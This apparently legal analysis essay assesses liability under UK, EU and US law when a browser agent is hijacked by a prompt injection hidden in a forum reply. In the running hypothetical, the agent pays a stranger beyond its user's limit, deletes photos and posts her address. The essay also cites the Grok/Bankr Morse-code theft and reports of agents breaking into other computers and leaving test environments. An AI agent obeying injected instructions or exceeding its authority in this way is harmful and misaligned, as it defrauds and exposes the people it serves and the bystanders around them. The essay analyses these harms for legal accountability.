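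The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes stronger duties on sites than the DSA does, but gives victims less help in getting compensation. Sites that host users' content must have proportionate systems for taking illegal content down swiftly once someone alerts them. They must also take preventive measures against a list of priority offences. The list includes fraud, so it probably covers the instruction to send Mara's money, but a forum would have weaker duties over an injection that only deleted files, because computer misuse isn't a priority offence.

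One of the preventive duties is to stop individuals "encountering" priority illegal content. The Act defines "encountering" content as reading, viewing, hearing or otherwise experiencing it. Even if a forum successfully argued that no individual encounters text that only software can read, it would still have to manage the risk that criminals use its service to commit a priority offence, and its duty to take content down doesn't depend on anyone having encountered it.

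Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act creates no right to damages for breach of these duties, so a British Mara would have to sue in negligence or contract. English negligence law is usually unfavourable to claims for pure economic loss, and the UK has kept a hosting exemption similar to the EU's. Woods adds that *Russmedia* does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

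### The verdict on Mara's forum in Spain

Mara has a reasonable chance of recovering the $2,400 from the forum, provided the researcher's notice identified the reply and explained the hidden instruction. Her best evidence would be a copy of the notice and the forum's confirmation of receipt, which would show when the forum learned of the danger. The same claim covers the photos, though a court would have to value them and might award little if she could have kept a backup. For both losses, the main risk is that she could not prove causation.

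She will probably recover nothing for the address unless the forum was slow to delete it after a request. Her sister is in the same position, but the GDPR gives her a claim of her own, which she would be unlikely to have against the forum in California.

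## Whether an agent vendor can claim a platform's immunity

In California, the forum probably isn't liable to Mara, because someone else wrote the hostile reply. Her agent vendor didn't write it either and will claim the same immunity. The closest American rulings mostly go against the companies, but they concern text that AI wrote, not payments or deletions that an agent carried out.

### The vendor's argument

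Section 230 protects providers of an "interactive computer service", a term that includes the makers of certain software. Under § 230(f)(4), this means software that can filter content, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, or search, forward, reorganise or translate it. The list, written in 1996, fairly describes an agent summarising a forum thread. The service must also give multiple users access to a server. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit found that antivirus software qualified because it fetched updates from the maker's servers. An agent whose model runs on the vendor's servers should therefore qualify, though one that runs entirely on Mara's laptop might not.

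The vendor would then argue that the harmful words were the attacker's. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues for extending Section 230 to generative AI. It relies on *Dyroff* and on *Force v. Facebook* (2019), in which a federal appeals court protected Facebook's use of algorithms that had suggested Hamas content to users. In both cases, the tools treated all content alike and the company had written none of it. A vendor can make the same argument about a model that processes every web page the same way. It can also cite *Green v. America Online*, where the harmful "information" was a signal that froze a computer.

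But § 230(f)(4) only makes the vendor eligible for immunity. The vendor must still show that Mara's claim treats it as a publisher and that someone else provided the information. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. The Ninth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a website can be immune for some of its content and liable for the rest.

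At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond picking or digesting content, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks the company behind a chatbot would be unprotected. Neither view binds a court, and both concern what a chatbot writes, which is only part of what an agent does.

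### Repeating, summarising and acting

Suppose a reviewer falsely claims that a seller's washing machines catch fire. If the agent shows Mara the review word for word and the seller sues the agent's vendor for defamation, the vendor has a very good defence because it has done what browsers and search engines do. Picking that review out of hundreds doesn't weaken the defence in California, where the Ninth Circuit treats matching users with content as publishing.

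A summary in new words is harder to classify. "Digest" arguably means exactly this, and a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to what made the review unlawful. But a federal judge in California took a stricter view of AI-written text in *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026). *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the case. Scammers had promoted Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram, and the victims alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced that language without the scammers' input, but he still treated the language as Meta's creation and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

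*Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. It doesn't quite settle whether immunity covers a faithful paraphrase, because the victims alleged that Meta's tool had added falsehoods. The vendor's position is much worse if the summary misstates the review, for example by blaming one seller for another's fires when no reviewer did. Villanueva points to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, where the Fourth Circuit denied protection to a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly produced the errors. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a court likewise held the data company LiveRamp responsible for the dossiers it compiled about people.

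The immunity argument is weakest when the agent acts on hidden instructions. Mara's complaint is that the vendor's product sent $2,400 to a stranger, not that it showed her something false. She never saw the reply; the vendor's model read it for her. The vendor could have prevented the payment by enforcing her $500 limit, without removing or altering anybody's post. Courts have allowed similar claims. The Ninth Circuit let the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* sue over a dangerous design, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims that Instagram is addictive. The alleged harm in the Massachusetts case came from the platform's design, not from users' posts, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026).

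The vendor can argue that the transfer wouldn't have happened without the attacker's text, and that Mara really wants it to screen other people's content. If she says the vendor should have detected and blocked the reply, she is asking for something close to what Green asked of AOL. She would do better to complain that the agent had no enforced spending limit and didn't ask her before paying.

A separate provision, § 230(c)(2)(B), protects companies that supply tools for blocking objectionable material, and *Zango* applied it to the antivirus maker. It could help a vendor whose filter wrongly hides an honest seller's listing, but it doesn't protect a vendor whose agent obeyed instructions from a dishonest seller.

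### What AI companies have argued in court

When the Daily Journal published *Defamation by chatbot*, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Some companies have not asked a court to do so. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court, the activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google sought dismissal on the grounds of damages, publication and actual malice, but not Section 230, and the judge refused in July. Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. An observer quoted by Fortune (2025) took this as recognition that the defence probably doesn't work for chatbots.

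That inference is reasonable for chatbots that make things up. Starbuck says that even the sources Google's AI cited were fabricated, so Google had no outside author to blame. A vendor whose agent read a real attacker's post has a stronger argument for immunity, and I expect at least one such vendor to try it.

A plaintiff who defeats the immunity defense can still lose the case. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June 2026 because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims, and two similar suits against Meta failed for the same reason in July. Mara bought no securities, but she would still have to prove her claim.

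### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

German courts have approached this question by asking whether an AI summary is the company's own statement. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on May 28 that it is. Two publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. A search for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with.

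The court gave three main reasons for treating the summary as Google's own:

1. Google's AI had presented the results in its own words and under its own headings, and had added advice on what to do.
2. The summary contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The source it listed first didn't mention the publishers at all.
3. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites over claims those sites never made, so without a remedy against Google they might have had none.

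Google therefore could not use the DSA's hosting exemption. It also could not rely on older German rulings under which a search engine has to act only after notice of an obvious violation. Those rulings rested on the idea that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and the Munich court pointed out that people can manage without AI summaries. The fact that users could check the links did not help Google either, because the summary read as a complete answer.

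Google tried to justify some of the claims with bad customer reviews. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court said that those reviews were about poor service, not about tricking people into subscriptions, and that review sites don't verify them. An assistant that turns reviews into accusations can't rely on the reviews as proof.

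Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court had already taken a different view in LG Berlin II (2026), where a perfume company objected to AI summaries that named cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that the search engine's operator was not using the trade marks itself, because users recognise such a summary as a new format for search results and its content depends on what other people have published.

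The Berlin and Munich rulings differ partly because of the facts and the law involved. The Berlin case was about trade marks, and the summaries reported what websites really said, whereas the Munich summary contained made-up information. But the courts also disagree about how much control a company has over its AI and how users understand the output. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes German courts as converging on liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but doesn't discuss the Berlin one. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter.

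The Munich judgment has two limits for someone in Mara's position. The court awarded no damages and only ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, an order German law allows without proof of fault. Its third reason would also be weaker in an injection case, because the victim has an outside author to sue, at least in theory. But the point about control applies more strongly to an agent than to a search summary, because the vendor decides whether the agent can make payments at all.

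### How the DSA would classify an assistant

The DSA's exemptions cover three kinds of service (conduits, caches and hosts), and it defines search engines separately. A browser agent like Mara's fits none of these well:

| Category | What it covers | How Mara's agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | Passing on data without selecting or changing it | The agent chooses what to read and writes new text |
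| Caching (Article 5) | Temporary copies that speed up delivery to other users | The agent reads pages in order to act on them |
| Hosting (Article 6) | Storing information at the request of the user who supplied it | This fits files Mara uploads, but the attacker never used the vendor's service |
| Online search engine (Article 3(j)) | Searching, in principle, all websites and returning results in any format | This fits an assistant that searches the web, but not one that sends money |

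The search engine category is the most plausible for a chatbot. Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. But the DSA has no separate exemption for search engines, and it leaves open which of its three exemptions, if any, they can use. The Munich court allowed Google none for its summaries.

The search engine label matters more for regulation, because search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the same systemic-risk duties as the largest platforms. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said it was examining the figures. If the Commission designated the feature, OpenAI would have to consider risks such as malicious instructions injected into web pages, but the designation would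 not decide whether OpenAI owes compensation to a user whose agent followed them.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, after users had generated sexualised images of real people with Grok. X's duties as a very large platform extend to the features it adds, so the Commission can address Grok through X without classifying it separately.

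### Companies that host the text and run the agent

Many marketplaces now offer assistants that read the reviews posted there. If a hostile review causes such an assistant to order the wrong machine on Mara's card, the same company hosted the review and supplied the assistant. American courts would examine each role separately, as *Roommates.com* requires.

The judge in *Bouck* dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230 on the same day. It concerned the same kind of scam, but the plaintiffs blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the advertisements, not its AI for writing them. By the judge's reasoning, the marketplace would be immune for hosting the review and ranking it highly, but not for the order its assistant placed.

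Mara may also find it easier to establish a duty of care against the assistant's operator than against a host. The judge in *Bouck* did not require a special relationship between Meta and the victims, because they alleged that Meta had done more than sit idle while fraudsters used its platforms. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) supports the same result more simply, arguing that a review site would be liable for the mistakes of people it hired to write its summaries, so using AI instead shouldn't excuse it.

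In Europe, the marketplace could lose its protection as a host because of what it learns as a vendor. Suppose its injection detector flags a review and keeps its assistant from reading it, but the marketplace leaves the review up, where other companies' agents can find it. The marketplace would then struggle to claim that it was unaware of the danger. Meta similarly argued in *Bouck* that it didn't know about the scam because software had reviewed the advertisements. The judge rejected this argument because Meta had chosen to use the software. Eric Goldman's blog fairly criticizes the judge for passing over the difficult question of when a machine's findings count as a company's knowledge. In California, the flagged review would not affect the marketplace's immunity as a host, but it would be useful evidence that the marketplace had been careless with its assistant.

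Villanueva applies a similar division to X. X is only a host when someone posts a fake war video made elsewhere, but if a user asks Grok whether the video is real, the answer is new information from the company's own system. X can still call Grok a neutral tool when Grok only finds other people's reporting, but that argument weakens once Grok gives a verdict that users are supposed to rely on. Villanueva found no clear rule from any court as of April 2026.

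In the Grok and Bankr theft, the attacker wrote the Morse code and Grok posted the decoded order. Since "translate" is on the list in § 230(f)(4), X could argue that an accurate translation was still the attacker's information. Bankr would have a much harder time making that argument, because its agent moved the tokens.

### Immunity and Mara's three losses

In California, Section 230 should not protect the vendor from claims over the $2,400 or the photos if Mara bases them on missing limits and confirmations. The vendor's best chance is the claim over the posted address, because that harm does come from publication. The vendor would argue that Mara supplied the address and that her claim treats the vendor as its publisher. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that information counts as "provided" by someone else only if a reasonable recipient would think that person had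 supplied it for publication online. Mara let her agent see her address so that a shop could deliver a washing machine. The defence should therefore fail against her, and against her sister, who supplied nothing.

The vendor's claim to immunity is even weaker in Spain. The DSA's exemptions cover storing or passing on another person's information, not sending money or deleting files. The agent also wrote the post containing the address, so the vendor is unlikely to qualify for the hosting exemption.

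## Negligence and product liability of agent vendors in the United States

Without immunity, the vendor has to answer Mara's claim on its merits. In California she can sue in negligence, arguing that the vendor was careless, or in product liability, arguing that the agent was defective. Either way, she must also show that the carelessness or defect caused her losses and that tort law compensates losses of that kind. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because tort law protects people against physical injury and property damage much more than against purely financial loss.

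### The duty of care

California Civil Code § 1714 makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and a company that sells a product owes that care to its users. The forum could argue that it had no duty to protect Mara from harm by somebody else. That argument is harder for the vendor to make because its own software sent the money.

A federal judge in Florida found a similar duty in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother sued over a chatbot app that her teenage son had used before his suicide. The judge reasoned that by releasing the app, the companies created a foreseeable risk that they could control, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent with access to a bank account.

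Mara's sister never used the agent, but that alone doesn't defeat her claim, because California has let bystanders sue the makers of defective cars since 1969. Her claim is harder than theirs because those bystanders were physically injured.

### Whether the vendor was careless

Courts often judge precautions by a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that under this test, a company is negligent only if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Suppose ordinary software that blocks any payment above the user's limit costs $200,000 a year to build and run. It would pay for itself if it prevented 84 thefts the size of Mara's each year. A vendor with a few thousand users might reasonably do without it, but I doubt that one with millions could.

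The vendor can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors skip the check too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that the owners of two tugs were negligent for not equipping them with working radios, although most tug owners didn't supply radios either.

Mara's main problem is evidence, since she doesn't know how the vendor built or tested the agent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to adopt a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence, modelled on one in product liability. If a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. An agent that sends $2,400 to a stranger when its user has allowed $500 for a washing machine seems to meet that test.

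Until courts accept that idea, Mara will depend on records. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that whoever controls an agent's logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of its prompts, actions and approvals. If the records were missing or selective, a court could infer that the complete records would have hurt the company. Such a rule would help Mara a good deal, because the vendor's log may hold the only surviving copy of the hostile reply.

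### Whether an agent is a product

Under product liability, Mara would not have to prove carelessness, but it covers products and not services, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls this distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does and expresses. That objection is fair in a dispute about a chatbot's words but weak when an agent moves money, since a bank transfer expresses no idea. The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

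SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a split among California's trial courts over whether online platforms are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the Los Angeles case over social media addiction, the judge threw out the product claims, reasoning that social media platforms are intangible services. In *Neville v. Snap*, over the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other Snapchat users, the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. Courts have also disagreed about Uber's app. Two California courts held that its main purpose was to provide transport, which is a service, while a federal court applying California law held that the app was a product.

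Mara's vendor would follow the two California courts and argue that its agent provides a service by running errands. Sharkey (2024) gives a good answer in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which is that courts exempted services from strict liability because professionals such as doctors and architects exercise individual judgment. No employee of the vendor considered Mara's request. She used the same software as every other customer, and a flaw in it could hurt them all at once, which is the kind of danger product liability developed to address.

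A ruling on chatbots may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is procedural and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge has let another wrongful death case proceed alongside the coordinated cases.

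The choice between product liability and negligence may matter less than the litigation over it suggests. The plaintiff in *K.G.M.* lost her product claims but won in negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers because it is flexible and accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Herbosch prefers product liability for developers and would use negligence mainly against users who knew an agent's risks and used it recklessly. But Herbosch points out that American courts usually treat a bad AI output as a design defect, and the usual test for such defects resembles negligence.

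### Two safer designs

California has two tests for a defective design. Under one, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Mara would argue that consumers can expect an agent to respect a $500 limit without understanding language models. The vendor would reply that the California Supreme Court, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reserved this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

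The other test weighs the design's benefits against its risks, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once Mara shows that the design contributed to her harm, the vendor must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states put that burden on the claimant.

One safer design would ask Mara to approve every payment. Yao proposes such a gate for any action that is irreversible, affects third parties or has serious financial or legal consequences. This is clearly feasible, because the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations. Approving a purchase would take Mara a few seconds. But if the model writes the approval request, the injection can make it describe the payment as "the washing machine", so ordinary software has to show the real recipient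 and amount. Users who see too many requests also tend to approve them without reading.

This safeguard is useful even when nobody attacks the agent. Yao describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he eventually paid nearly €4,000. A vendor that knows of such incidents has reason to control payments, whatever it thinks of the risk of attack.

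The other safer design would keep the agent out of Mara's logged-in accounts while it reads the web. The hostile reply then could not reach her bank or post under her name. This would remove much more of the product's usefulness, because many people want an agent so that it can use their accounts. Mara would do better to propose a narrower version, in which the agent reads forums logged out and opens only the shop account she chose for the purchase.

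| Loss | Approval before each payment | Reading the web logged out |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | Prevents it, if Mara sees the real recipient and amount | Prevents it, if the agent has no other way to pay |
| Photos | No effect | No effect if the agent can still reach her files |
| Home address | No effect | Prevents a post from her account |

Neither design would have saved the photos, so Mara needs a third proposal, such as having the agent ask before deleting files or move them to a recoverable bin, as ordinary software commonly does. I expect a jury to accept the approval step and the enforced spending limit most readily, since the vendor would struggle to name a benefit of letting an agent overspend.

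Yao would impose strict liability on different grounds. If an agent chooses an unauthorised way of doing what its user asked, as in Davos, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent pursues an aim that its user never saw, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons work for private business. The employee comparison fits Mara's case, because the transfer had nothing to do with buying a washing machine. It explains well why Mara should not be to blame, but the employment rule behind it only releases the employer and makes nobody else liable. Yao has to add a design defect to hold the developer liable, so Mara would still have to satisfy one of California's tests for such a defect.

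In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch suggests another route to strict liability, arguing that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a faulty batch of parts. A maker is liable for such a defect however careful it was. This approach would suit a case where the vendor never trained its model to resist injections, but it would be difficult to apply where the vendor had trained its model extensively to resist them and still failed, because no known training data makes a model immune.

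### When a warning is enough

A warning is useful when it tells people about a danger they can avoid. "AI can make mistakes, so check its work" would not have helped Mara, because she could not see the hidden text and the money was gone before she had anything to check. American courts also generally refuse to let a warning replace a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted.

A warning might suffice if the vendor gave it at the right moment and offered a real choice. For example, before opening the forum, the agent could warn the user that text on the page might make it misuse her accounts, and offer to continue logged out. Under Yao's proposal, a user who knowingly accepts a specific risk may have to bear more of the loss, but general consent to autonomous operation would not cover every serious act that follows. Herbosch similarly argues that users should be responsible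 only to the extent that they can make an informed decision, and notes that many AI systems are so complex that their risks are hard to explain.

The vendor's duty to warn continues after it supplies the agent. Sharkey cites a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a seller may have to warn customers about a substantial risk that it discovers later. If a researcher sent the vendor a working attack in March and the vendor told nobody, Mara could base a claim on its failure to warn her. She would have to show that she would have acted on a warning.

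Her sister would never have received a warning. The post on Eric Goldman's blog raises a similar question about *Garcia*, where the judge accepted the mother's claim that she would have acted on a warning, even though her son was the one using the app. Only a safer design helps people who don't use the product themselves.

### The criminal third party

The vendor will argue that the attacker, not its product, caused the loss. OpenAI is using a similar defence in Florida. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that a woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned.

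A crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if it was foreseeable. Under § 449 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not excuse the defendant if its likelihood is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a locksmith who installs a broken lock can be liable for a burglary. A California appeals court applied similar reasoning to product design in *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), where a piece of concrete thrown from an overpass went through a truck's windshield and injured the driver. The court ordered a new trial because flying objects are a foreseeable danger to a windshield, even when someone throws them on purpose.

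Mara's case is much closer to the windshield case than to the Florida shooting. The gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to help commit his own crime, whereas Mara's attacker exploited a kind of weakness in the agent that large vendors pay people to test for. I don't expect the vendor to succeed by arguing that it could not have predicted this particular reply, because California courts already ask whether the general type of event was foreseeable. Yao accepts that a developer can rarely predict the exact failure, but takes seriously other scholars' view that courts should ask about the general type.

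A vendor's own safety tests become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing dangers. Sharkey expects the opposite, because makers of drugs and other products keep testing them to avoid lawsuits. Ramakrishnan's concern seems less serious for prompt injection than it might be for other risks. Brave, Zenity and many others attack agents and publish the results, so a vendor can't stay ignorant by refusing to test.

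Mara must also show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. She can easily show this for a spending limit, which would certainly have blocked the transfer. It is harder to show for an injection detector, because detectors miss some attacks. Under the ordinary rule, she recovers her full loss if a detector would probably have stopped the attack, and nothing otherwise. Herbosch would borrow a rule that some courts use in medical cases, which awards damages in proportion to the lost chance. If a detector would have had a 30% chance of stopping the attack, Mara would receive $720 of her $2,400. California's appeals courts have rejected that rule even in medical cases, so she should base her case on the spending limit.

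### The $2,400 and the economic loss rule

Mara cannot avoid the rule against recovering pure economic loss by showing that her loss was foreseeable. The rule applies in product liability as well as negligence. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), the California Supreme Court said that strict liability covers physical injury and damage to other property, but not the financial losses of a buyer whose truck doesn't work properly. The court reasoned that the buyer and seller can deal with such losses in their contract.

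An exception applies where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant owner could sue a contractor whose slow renovation had cost him business, even though his landlord had hired the contractor. But in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a borrower could not sue his bank in negligence for purely financial losses arising from his loan contract. Mara has a contract with her vendor, so the vendor will rely on *Sheen*.

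Courts tend to classify stolen money as economic loss in suits against a company that was merely careless. She could argue that theft of her property is different from a disappointing purchase, and the distinction has some appeal because she can sue the attacker for converting the same $2,400.

Mara's best way around the economic loss rule is to prove that the vendor hid something. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not bar a fraudulent concealment claim if the claim is independent of the contract and the concealment exposed the claimant to a risk that the parties had not reasonably contemplated. Her claim might meet this test if the vendor advertised a secure agent while withholding a report of a working attack. She would need evidence that the vendor hid the danger intentionally, which she is unlikely to have before she sues.

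Ramakrishnan proposes a more general solution. Courts would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Whether this covers a hijacked agent, and so all three of Mara's losses, depends on whether courts compare the agent to a thief or to a human assistant whom a fraudster tricked into sending money. A person who stole money, destroyed photos and published a home address would be a wrongdoer, but the tricked assistant would be a victim too.

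### The photos and the address

The economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for property damage, so the vendor will deny that deleted photos are property. It could cite *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003), where a California appeals court held that a database crash was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy because the storage equipment was undamaged. But that decision interpreted the wording of a policy. Mara can cite *Kremen v. Cohen*, where the court protected an intangible domain name, and argue that the agent physically altered the disk that stored her photos. No California decision clearly settles the point, but I think she has the better argument, because destroying someone's only copy of a photo does the same harm whether it is on paper or on a disk.

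The loss is also hard to value. The cost of trying to recover the files is straightforward, but family photos have no market price. California Civil Code § 3355 allows damages for an item's "peculiar value" to its owner only if the defendant knew about that value beforehand or acted willfully. A vendor that processes millions of folders will say it knew nothing about this one. California courts also rarely award damages for distress over negligent damage to property.

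Recovering damages for the exposed address would be even harder. California's data breach statute provides fixed damages without proof of loss, but it covers items such as account numbers with their passwords, not a home address alone. If Mara or her sister had to pay for new locks, the vendor would argue that the cost was pure economic loss. If someone used the address to threaten them, they could sue for serious distress, but neither could count on winning.

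### The vendor and the model developer

If another company made the model, Mara can also sue that company. Sharkey notes that California holds suppliers of defective components strictly liable, partly because a supplier may be the only company the victim can reach. In *Garcia*, the judge let the mother proceed against Google as a component maker because she alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app. The post on Eric Goldman's blog warns that this reasoning could make every company that licenses a model liable for what others build with it.

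California law is narrower than that. A supplier is generally liable only if the component was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product. A developer that sold general access to a model, explained its weakness to injections and left the payment controls to the vendor has a good defence. It would be more exposed if it had advertised the model as safe for unattended payments or helped the vendor to build the agent. The model's share of the blame may also vary between agents, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

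If both companies are liable, California's Civil Code § 1431.2 makes each responsible for all of Mara's economic damages, including the cost of recovering the photos. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. For distress, a negligent defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a jury awards $10,000 for distress and assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the model developer. Mara can collect $3,000 from the vendor and $1,000 from the developer, but she will probably never collect the attacker's $6,000 share.

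### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A California statute known as AB 316 took effect in January 2026. Yao explains that it bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously. Mara's vendor therefore can't avoid liability simply by saying that the agent decided on its own to send the money.

AB 316 preserves other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the vendor can still argue that the attacker was at fault. The economic loss rule also still applies. The statute covers people who use AI as well, so if Mara's sister sued her, Mara could not defend herself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously either.

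### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2003 it settled with the clothing company Guess after an attacker used SQL injection to read credit card numbers from the company's website. Guess had assured online customers that it protected their information, but the FTC alleged that it had neglected simple, well-known defences. The company paid no fine but had to set up a security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years.

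An agent vendor that calls its product secure takes the same risk. The complaint about well-known defences is harder to apply to agents, because prompt injection has no complete fix. The FTC would have to focus on available limits, such as payment approvals. A vendor wouldn't necessarily escape an FTC case by blaming the hacker. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC sue a hotel group over poor security after criminals had stolen customers' data.

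FTC chair Andrew Ferguson used to be sceptical of such cases. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for misuse that others might commit, and the FTC cancelled the order in 2025.

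On September 25, 2026, Ferguson took a firmer line on agents, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to avoid responsibility. The tool comparison works well for a company whose own agents break into other computers, as OpenAI's did in July. It is less useful in Mara's case, because the attacker told the tool to transfer her money, and the vendor's responsibility comes from having built a tool that follows strangers' instructions.

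The FTC has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. Several developers signed safety commitments at the White House in September. Roll Call reported that President Trump called them "morally binding", but Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could enforce them, much as it enforced Guess's promise to its customers. None of this would compensate Mara, because consumers can't sue under the FTC Act and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the agency to win refunds for them.

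### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether software is a product. Senators introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* on September 29, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties (AIP, 2025). The bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care or for supplying a defective AI product, and deployers liable for substantially modifying or misusing the product (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*, 2025). Developers would also have to provide adequate instructions (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). The bill would override conflicting state laws but let states provide stronger protections, so Mara could probably keep the benefit of AB 316.

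The bill has not left committee, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing their own proposals on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes's *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Other proposals include Senator Hawley's bill on hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) and one to help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The most worrying proposal for Mara would be a Senate draft that creates a federal duty of care but overrides state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If its final wording were broad, she could lose the benefit of AB 316 and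 perhaps some of her other state-law claims.

### The verdict on Mara's vendor in California

Mara has a strong case that the vendor was at fault. It could have enforced her $500 limit, the danger was well known, and the attacker's crime is unlikely to excuse the vendor. If the court classifies the agent as a service, she can make nearly the same case in negligence.

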